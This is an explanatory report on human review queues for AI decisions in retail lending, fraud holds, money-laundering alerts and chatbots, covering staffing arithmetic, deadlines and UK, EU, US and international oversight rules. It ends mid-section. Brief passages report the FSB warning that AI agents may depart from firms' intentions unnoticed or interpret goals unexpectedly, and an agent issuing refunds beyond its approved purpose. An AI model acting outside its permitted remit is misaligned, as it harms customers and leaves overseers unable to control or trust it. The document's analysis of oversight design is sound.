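# Human Review Queues for AI Decisions in Retail Finance: Capacity, Fallback and Incident Routing

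## What is a review queue, and which retail finance decisions pass through one?

Banks, lenders and payment firms use AI systems to make or propose decisions about their retail customers, meaning private individuals and small businesses. The systems score loan applications, stop payments that look fraudulent, compare identity documents with faces and answer questions in chat windows. The software settles most cases within seconds, and the rest go to employees. A review queue is the set of cases that an automated system has sent to people and that are waiting for a decision. The referral rate is the share of all cases that the system sends to a person.

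Firms keep such queues partly because models do badly on unusual cases and partly because law and supervisors require a person to be involved in some decisions. While a case is in the queue, the customer may be waiting for a loan or unable to make a legitimate payment. The longer a reviewer spends on one case, the longer everyone behind it waits.

### One loan application, from score to record

A hypothetical lender offers small loans online. Its model handles 1,200 applications an hour. It decides 1,140 alone and refers the other 60 (5%) to seven reviewers, who take an average of six minutes per case.

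Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a £1,500 loan. The lender's model estimates the probability that she will fail to repay. The system approves the loan if the estimate is below a lower cut-off set by the lender, refuses it if the estimate is above an upper cut-off, and refers the application to a person if the estimate is between the two. (A lender can also add rules that refer a case whatever the estimate, for example when the software cannot read a bank statement.) The plumber's income varies from month to month, and her estimate falls between the cut-offs.

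Her application enters the queue with a time stamp, her data, the score and, if the designers included it, the reason for the referral. Seven reviewers, each closing ten cases an hour, can close 70 an hour, and 60 arrive, so utilisation (incoming work divided by the work the reviewers can do in the same time) is about 86%. The team can keep up on average, but she may still have to wait because applications arrive in bunches and some take far longer than the average six minutes.

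The lender also needs a deadline for each case and an expiry default, which is what happens to a case if reviewers don't decide it in time. Cases still open after their deadline form the backlog. Under the expiry default, the lender's system might refuse the plumber automatically, or keep her application open and send her an apology. Either way, no person has looked at her case, so the expiry default is itself a decision rule, and it applies most often when the team is busiest.

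When a reviewer opens the file, he follows a standard operating procedure, the written steps for that type of case. He might read six months of the applicant's bank statements and check her tax return. If he sees the model's score first, he may accept it without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias. He can then approve the loan, refuse it, offer a smaller sum or ask for another document. If he asks for a document, the case has to wait for the customer, and the lender must decide whether that wait counts towards the review time.

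The final step is to record what the system proposed, what the reviewer decided and why, and when the case arrived, came up for review and closed. The lender needs those times to tell a slow review from a long wait, and the original proposal to count overrides, which are decisions in which the reviewer departs from the proposal.

Reviewers sometimes notice an incident, which is a failure that affects more than one case and needs containment, repair or notification. For example, the software might misread every statement from one bank. The lender may then have to switch the model off and use its fallback, the arrangement for continuing to make decisions when the AI system is unavailable or untrustworthy.

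### The main queues

Credit referrals make up one of six common types of review queue. In the fraud and money-laundering queues, staff use the word "alert" for a case that a monitoring system has flagged as possibly fraudulent or suspicious. A false positive is a legitimate case that the system flags, holds or refuses by mistake.

| Queue | What the AI does | What the person decides | Who suffers from a wrong decision | Who suffers from a late one |
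|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit referrals | Scores applications and refers the uncertain ones | Whether to lend, and how much | A sound applicant who gets no loan; a borrower who takes on debt she cannot repay, and the lender with her | The applicant, who may turn to dearer credit |
| Payment fraud holds | Scores each payment and stops the suspicious ones | Whether to release or block the money | The fraud victim, or the firm that refunds him; an honest payer whose payment fails | Payer and payee, for instance a tenant and a landlord on rent day |
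| Money-laundering alerts | Searches transactions for suspicious patterns | Whether to close the alert or report the customer to the authorities | Victims of the crime behind the money; an innocent customer who may lose her account | The public, since the money moves on while the alert waits |
| Identity checks | Compares documents with a photograph or with other records | Whether the applicant is who he claims to be | The person whose identity a thief has used; a genuine customer whom the firm turns away | The new customer, who has no account for his wages |
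| Disputes and complaints | Sorts cases, summarises the file, proposes an outcome | Who bears a loss, and whether the firm owes redress | A customer left with a loss that was not hers; a merchant who refunds a valid sale | The customer who is out of pocket, and others whom the same fault goes on to hit |
| Chatbot handovers | Answers customers and passes some conversations to staff | What the customer needs and what help to offer | A customer in difficulty who gets the wrong help | The same customer, who may give up before anyone replies |

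The deadlines differ because delay causes harm faster in some cases than in others. A chat handover is little use after a few minutes. A held payment can wait somewhat longer, until the rent or house purchase it was meant for falls due. A loan applicant may tolerate a day, though a competitor might answer in seconds. A money-laundering alert often concerns a payment that has already gone out, so the customer may not know about the review, and the pressure to act quickly comes from the firm's legal duties.

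The queues also require different skills. A fraud reviewer may need to phone a frightened customer whom a criminal has coached to lie to the bank, while a money laundering investigator pieces together months of transactions across several accounts. A firm that is short of reviewers in one queue therefore can't simply move them from another. A single firm-wide count of cases awaiting review would also combine cases that take minutes with cases that take days.

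Chatbot handovers also depend on the chatbot recognising who needs a person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), one firm in the good examples kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also cautioned firms against relying too much on language models to spot vulnerability without proper tests and safeguards, and criticised rigid automated journeys that put barriers in front of vulnerable customers.

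A customer whom the chatbot fails to flag never enters the queue, so a short queue may mean that few customers need help or that the chatbot is missing those who do. Similarly, the hypothetical lender's reviewers see 60 applications an hour and learn nothing from them about errors among the other 1,140.

### Before, during or after the decision

People can get involved at different stages of a decision, and the stage largely determines the workload and the deadline. The plumber's application has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Every such case takes review time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of referrals, and the customer has to wait until the review is finished.

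With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An operator might monitor the model's rejection rate and halt the model if the rate jumps. The workload grows with the hours of monitoring and hardly at all with the number of cases, but the operator has little time to react. At 1,200 applications an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for fifteen minutes reaches 300 applicants.

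Review after the fact begins once the decision has taken effect. Much anti-money-laundering work is done this way, as is a weekly check on a sample of automatic refusals. Often no customer is pressing for an answer, so this work is the easiest to postpone when another queue fills up. Its usefulness depends on whether the firm can undo the decision. A lender can reopen a refused application, but money sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable.

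Customers can also trigger a review by objecting to a decision, and some laws give them a right to one. The firm can't control how many requests it gets or when they arrive. Suppose that the invented lender's customers contest 1 in 100 of its 1,140 automatic decisions an hour, and that these reviews also take six minutes each. That adds about 11 cases an hour to the 60 referrals, for a total of 71, but the seven reviewers can handle only 70. The requests would probably also come in waves, because a faulty model can wrongly refuse many customers at once.

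An expiry default can shift a queue from review before a decision takes effect to review afterwards, without anybody choosing the change. If a firm holds suspicious payments for a reviewer but releases them when a deadline passes, it has a human in the loop only while reviewers keep up with the queue. On busy days, payments that nobody has examined by the deadline go through, and any review of them happens later.

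European supervisors ask for different levels of human oversight for different decisions. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said that people should check the results of AI credit assessments, and should check at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not only at its end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks may highly automate identity checks and fraud detection if they keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". But Merkeviciute also raised concerns about false positives in fraud detection. Those concerns are in tension with minimal oversight, because a person who monitors totals will seldom notice one honest customer whose payment the system has blocked.

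AI agents put more strain on this arrangement because they plan and carry out several steps, such as starting a payment, without a person directing each one. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, made a non-binding proposal that firms require human approval for an agent's high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold. Reuters (2026) also reported the board's warning that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. Firms doubt that case-by-case approval can keep pace. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with regulated firms in late 2025, where participants said that agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

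Cost is another reason for firms to move people from approving cases to watching systems. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, while the language model's computing charges made up 20 to 25%. Pan works for a technology vendor, and the estimate covers one kind of agent, so it's a poor guide to the cost of a credit or fraud queue. But if the proportions are even roughly typical, firms have a strong incentive to make this change.

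### How far firms have automated

The best-known figures on automated decisions in UK finance are now two years old. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for which the Bank and the FCA gathered responses from 118 firms. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. The regulators classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. The invented lender's system works this way. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of use cases.

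The two authorities published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one use, and 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and execute actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Automated customer communication was more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments.

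The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of firms and covers only agents. A conventional credit model that approves loans by itself doesn't count as an agent. Conventional models are common: in 2024 the most frequent type, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The 9% figure therefore doesn't show how many firms already let an older kind of model approve or refuse customers.

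There are other reasons to read the results with care. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest respondents account for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that the firms rated highly material.

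*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 organisations worldwide, including 352 financial firms. Of those firms, 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). For AI of any kind, 74% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage in customer support, 57% in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. These three uses feed directly into the chatbot, fraud and credit queues. None of these percentages gives a referral rate, because they count firms or systems rather than decisions.

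UK consumers may be more willing to delegate decisions to AI than firms' caution suggests. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and found that 1 in 5 UK adults were already open to AI making decisions for them. It also expects AI systems to initiate transactions and execute decisions within agreed limits. Reviewers would then move from approving individual cases to monitoring systems, and the firms in the 2026 survey look weaker at monitoring. While 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT.

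## What do law and supervisors require of human review?

The move from approving cases to monitoring systems is mostly lawful, because few binding rules require a person to approve each case. European and British data protection law lets software make many decisions alone under certain conditions, mainly that the customer can have a person review the decision. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, but doesn't require a person to read the application. Most of what supervisors have written about reviewers' skills, authority and workload is guidance. A firm can depart from it without breaking the law, but it is a fair indication of what examiners will ask about.

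### The right to a person in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A firm may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, authorised by law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

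If the invented lender operated in Germany, Article 22 would mainly affect the 1,140 applications an hour that its model decides alone, and would hardly affect the 60 that reviewers decide. The article therefore adds work to the review queue from cases that did not originally go to reviewers, like the 11 contested decisions an hour in the earlier example.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the score and the decision. It held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a number and that the lender took the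 decision. The Court reasoned that this view would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so the judgment gives little guidance on a lender that departs from the score in, say, one case in five. The case also concerned an outside agency, so applying the judgment to a lender's own model and reviewers is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities already treat token involvement as no involvement. Under those guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data.

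A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model doesn't show whether reviewers are really involved in decisions, since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good model. To show real involvement, a lender needs evidence of what reviewers looked at, as well as a count of overrides. A later section covers whether reviewers catch errors.

Regulators can also punish a firm for what it does after an automated decision. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it did not give adequate explanations to applicants who asked why its software had refused them credit cards despite their good credit records. The violation concerned the applicants' rights to information, although the fine is sometimes taken as a penalty for deciding without a person. A review queue must therefore let whoever answers a complaint find out why the model refused the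 application.

For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, goes further than Article 22. A consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if an employee took the final decision. She can then obtain an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers only loans for private purposes, so the plumber could not use it for a loan to repair her work van.

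The strictest EU rule on human review is in the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation and applies from 10 July 2027. Firms may use automated decisions when checking customers, but decisions such as refusing or ending a customer relationship must be subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. This applies whether or not the customer asks for it, so the reviewers' workload will depend on how many such decisions the software proposes.

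### The AI Act and credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. The high-risk class excludes systems that detect financial fraud and software that only verifies a person's claimed identity. The human oversight duties therefore apply most clearly to credit referrals among the six common queues. These duties cover the self-employed plumber, because she is an individual, but not a limited company that applies for the same loan.

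Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. The lender could probably comply with a human on the loop who watches the 1,140 automatic decisions, if that person can actually interpret the results and intervene. The two duties also depend on each other, because effective review needs both a screen that shows more than a score and a well-trained reviewer who can disagree with the result without a manager's permission.

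These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so lenders must already provide a human reviewer to customers who contest an automatic refusal.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. In the public remarks described in the previous section, its officials distinguish credit assessments from fraud detection in much the same way as the Act does. Because of the exception for fraud systems, Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an honest customer whose account is blocked by her bank, even though the block can harm her as badly as a refused loan would. She may still be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if the block affects her significantly enough.

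### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited the GDPR and has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Firms now need to fit an automated decision into one of the three permitted situations only if it relies on sensitive data, such as health information. They must still tell the customer about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

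These safeguards apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". In judging whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a credit score does. The more a reviewer's decision rests on the score, the harder it is for the lender to argue that the reviewer was meaningfully involved. British law reaches a similar result to the SCHUFA judgment by a different route, and it also sets no threshold. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

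The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote its *Guidance on AI and data protection* under the earlier law. It says reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also asks firms to give staff suitable training, incentives and support. If the lender pays its seven reviewers by the number of cases they close, following the score is the quickest way for them to earn more, even if they have formal authority to overrule it.

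The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It doesn't require a person to review each decision, but a firm that leaves struggling customers stuck with a chatbot could breach it. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 considers where the market is going and doesn't itself place obligations on firms.

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, which followed in October, are closer to everyday work. The FCA criticises rigid automated journeys, which implies that vulnerable customers need a workable way to reach a person. A firm with a fully staffed queue could still fall short of this standard if customers can't work out how to reach it.

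### American guidance for banks and their examiners

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules require a lender that refuses the plumber credit to give her its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A fully automated lender can comply if it can identify those reasons.

Bank supervisors have added two sets of guidance, and which one is relevant depends on the kind of software. *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern conventional statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued it in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing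 to follow it. They left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI because they consider both new and quickly changing. Their definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, such as one that holds every payment above a certain sum.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework that largely fills the gap for generative and agentic systems. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners how they might assess banks' AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Its overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions might be riskier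 than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents.

The OCC illustrates the principle with four tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), an examiner would assign a use of AI to a tier based on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. The profiles and examples below follow the summary in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

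| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself; hard or impossible to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agents; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high effect | AI-assisted underwriting; agent-initiated messages to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
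| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with a mandatory human in the loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No direct action and no exposure of customer or financial data; people in full control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; employees' general questions |

Lending appears in three of the four tiers. An AI system that decides on loans in real time is in Tier 1, one that assists an underwriter is in Tier 2, and one that summarises internal documents for a credit memo is in Tier 3. The tier depends largely on how much the person still does. Releasing a fraud hold probably ranks above a money-laundering alert because it is harder to reverse.

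The tiers are illustrations, and the OCC attaches no fixed controls to them. They also don't fit the invented lender well. Its model makes real-time credit decisions, which sounds like Tier 1, but if the model is a conventional statistical one, the April guidance is more relevant than the new framework. Replacing it with a generative system would make the new framework relevant, even if the applicants, cut-offs and seven reviewers stayed the same. The lender would also have to be a bank that the OCC supervises. State-chartered banks answer to other authorities, and Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

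#### What the OCC looks for in a reviewer

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the OCC's view of substantive oversight. A reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority in order to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. For the plumber's loan, expertise would mean being able to read the accounts of someone with an uneven income, and information would include her bank statements and the reason for the referral. Capacity would mean enough time for the review, and authority would mean being able to approve the loan against the model's advice.

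Capacity is the most unusual of the four because laws and regulators elsewhere have addressed competence and authority much more. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC cautions that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may adjust the level of human involvement to suit a system's operating volume, consequences, autonomy and reversibility.

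The invented lender shows how high volume can leave reviewers too little time for a real review. Its seven reviewers have 420 working minutes an hour between them, or seven minutes for each of the 60 referrals, and a case takes six on average. If referrals doubled to 120 an hour, they would have three and a half minutes for each. The lender could let the queue grow, or the reviewers could start approving whatever the model proposed. If they did, the records would still show a human decision on every application, and the reviewers would still have their expertise, information and formal authority.

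This also matters for the tiers, because a bank can present a system as less risky by pointing to the person who approves its output. Crowell & Moring advise banks whose risk assessments rely on human review to make sure the human role isn't reduced to "a nominal click". If it is, the bank has put the system in the wrong tier and will probably have chosen controls that are too weak.

According to Crowell & Moring, activity outside an AI agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. A reviewer who sees only a sensible-looking refund, for instance, can't tell whether the agent had permission to issue it. The reviewer also needs a record of the steps the agent took and of what it was allowed to do.

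#### How much force the framework has

Lawyers' summaries of the OCC's framework differ in how firmly they state this. A National Law Review article says a designated reviewer "must have" the necessary expertise, information, authority and capacity, while Greenberg Traurig writes that the reviewer "may need" them. The softer wording is closer to the OCC's text, which describes throughout what controls "could" or "may" involve. The framework is for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

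An examiner who finds a weak review process also has limited power to force a change. The usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must address. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that a departure from the framework is not enough by itself to justify one. A bank whose reviewers click through hundreds of approvals may therefore receive no formal finding until something else goes wrong. The consequences could then be serious, since a bank that wrongly closes money-laundering alerts may breach the Bank Secrecy Act, which is binding whatever software the bank used.

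### International guidance on AI agents

The final version of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) text, dated 15 October 2026, calls for closer human oversight than the June draft did. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. According to *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), from the Greek trade publication InfoCom, the intensity of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

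A trigger is a rule about which cases enter the queue, so it largely determines the reviewers' workload. The FSB leaves the choice of triggers to firms. A bank might require approval whenever an agent proposes a payment above £5,000 or to someone the customer has never paid. If the triggers are too broad, reviewers will face the high-volume approvals that worry the OCC, but narrowing them too far lets the agent act alone in cases where a person could have prevented a loss.

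The FSB also withdrew a suggestion in the draft that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for review because a manager checking a new employee's work knows what sort of mistakes people make, and assumes that someone who handles ten routine cases well will probably handle the eleventh. An agent may fail on the eleventh for reasons that would not occur to the manager. The FSB added that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank would need to revisit its approval triggers after such a change, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

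The FSB's practices do not bind banks directly, though national supervisors can draw on them. The FSB's June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), includes a notice that the FSB's activities create no legal rights or obligations. In slides with the same title for a July event, the FSB described the practices as a reference, mainly for boards and senior managers, and not as an international standard.

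The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a similar approach in the AI risk management guidelines it proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025. A firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The reliance rating raises the same difficulty as the OCC's tiers, because a firm may overstate how much its reviewers contribute.

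### The argument over prescriptive rules

None of the laws described here sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. The GDPR gives a firm one month to respond when a customer exercises her rights, and the firm can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. The deadline limits how long she waits but doesn't guarantee any minimum review time. The "necessary support" in Article 26 of the AI Act could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work, but the article doesn't specify this.

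The financial industry wants supervisors to keep avoiding prescriptive rules. In its July response to the FSB, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked for a principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral approach, and argued that sound practices and case studies should not become such rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI carries its own risks, a point the final report kept.

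There are good practical reasons for this position. A limit of ten cases an hour would suit the invented lender's reviewers, who need six minutes per case, but it would be far too loose for a money-laundering investigator and possibly too strict for someone who releases obviously legitimate payments. A fixed number could also become a target, and a firm whose cases had grown harder might keep giving each one six minutes. The American agencies similarly note in their April guidance that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another.

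Requiring human review everywhere also becomes impractical at high volume. If AI agents handle millions of payments, requiring a person to approve each one would either stop the service or lead people to approve payments without real review, which supervisors want to avoid. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's June draft as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. Using one AI system to monitor another reduces the number of cases that reach people, but someone still has to decide which cases the monitoring system should refer and check what it misses.

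Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, argues that the OCC's framework leaves refused borrowers unprotected because it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), which relays the group's own material, reports that the group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

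Parts of this criticism are too strong. Existing law already entitles refused applicants to reasons, and the OCC does address explanations. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for the notice sent to a refused applicant. Better Markets also complains that the framework omits the responsibility of boards and senior managers, but Morrison Foerster describes a governance component under which boards and managers may assign responsibilities and name accountable executives.

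The group has a stronger case when it calls the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster, the governance component allows for the possibility that a board will set one. Better Markets' broader worry is also reasonable, because a principle such as "adequate capacity" protects applicants only if someone outside the bank can tell when capacity becomes inadequate.

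Because the law sets no number, the evidence has to come from the bank's own records. Crowell & Moring say that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. For the invented lender, the useful records would show how long each reviewer had a file open, what material the reviewer consulted, and how both changed when the queue was long. If the average review fell from six minutes to two every Monday morning while the approval rate moved closer to the model's proposals, an examiner would have good reason to doubt that Monday's applicants got a meaningful review.

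## How many reviewers does a queue need?

The number of reviewers a queue needs depends on how many cases arrive, how long each review takes and how long a case can wait. Deadlines limit that wait to anywhere from half an hour for a suspicious payment in Brazil to three months for some disputed card purchases in the United States. If the lender's reviewers cut their six-minute reviews to two minutes every Monday morning, too few of them are probably on duty then.

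### Deadlines and expiry defaults

| Case | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| US loan application | Notice of the decision within 30 days of a completed application | No automatic outcome; the lender has broken the rule |
| US error claim on a bank transfer or debit card | 10 business days, or 45 days (90 in some cases) if the bank provisionally credits the customer | The customer should have the disputed money after 10 business days |
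| US error claim on a credit card | Two full billing cycles, and no more than 90 days | No automatic decision |
| US suspicious activity report | 30 calendar days after the bank detects the grounds for it, or 60 if it has no suspect | No automatic outcome; the report is late |
| UK complaint | Eight weeks, or 15 business days for most payment complaints | The customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
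| UK reimbursement claim after a payment scam | Five business days, or up to 35 if the bank needs more information | No automatic decision |
| Suspicious Pix payment in Brazil | 30 minutes on business days from 8:00 to 20:00, and 60 minutes at all other times | Disputed: rejection or payment |

The 30 days for a US loan application come from Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and start when the application is complete. According to America's Credit Unions' *Inquiries, Applications & Regulation B*, that happens once the lender has all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type of loan. If a US lender always asks self-employed applicants for a tax return, the days the plumber spends looking for hers don't count toward the 30, although separate notice duties apply to incomplete applications.

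For bank transfers and debit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives a bank ten business days to decide whether an error occurred. The bank can take up to 45 days if it first credits the customer with the disputed amount, including any interest due. It may hold back up to $50 of that credit if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorised. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases, transfers that began outside a US state, and transfers within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account.

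Provisional credit is an expiry default that protects the customer but makes more work for the bank. Staff have to tell her about the credit within two business days. If they later decide against her, they must explain why in writing, tell her they are taking the money back, and honour certain payments from the account for five more business days. Each late claim therefore adds tasks for a team that is already behind. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that examiners have seen banks run past the ten days without giving the credit they owed.

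The deadline for reporting suspicious activity is a much weaker guide to how long an alert may wait. *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), counts 30 days from the bank's "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. According to BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, that means the point in a review when the bank concludes that it knows of, or has reason to suspect, reportable activity. On this reading, the 30 days don't start while an alert is unopened, so the bank needs its own limit for unopened alerts. This reading may become harder to defend as AI systems start to write out the grounds for suspicion, because the bank would then hold the reasons before any person had read them.

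The UK deadlines in the table are the FCA's long-standing limits for complaints and the scam reimbursement limits that took effect in October 2024. Both are much longer than the few hours of work a typical case takes. Much of the time is spent waiting for a customer or another bank to reply, and extra reviewers can't shorten that wait.

#### The half-hour hold in Brazil

Pix is the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank. Payments settle in seconds and are final, so a bank that suspects fraud has to act before the money leaves. The central bank's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* allows the bank to hold a payment for up to 30 minutes during the day on weekdays, and up to 60 minutes at night or at any time on weekends. Summaries of the rule often omit the weekend limit. The time runs from when the bank receives the customer's order. The bank must tell the customer that it suspects fraud and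 let her cancel the payment while it decides.

Sources conflict on whether a held Pix payment goes through or is rejected when the time for review runs out. The Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020) requires the payer's bank to reject a transfer if authorisation takes longer than the maximum. But in *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Pix fraud, expired holds go through "as the regulation requires". The English translation of the resolution lacks some amendments from 2025 and 2026, so it can't settle which account is right today. When a bank has too few reviewers, letting expired payments through means that fraud victims lose money, while rejecting them mostly harms honest customers, because most alerts are false positives.

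#### From a deadline to a permissible wait

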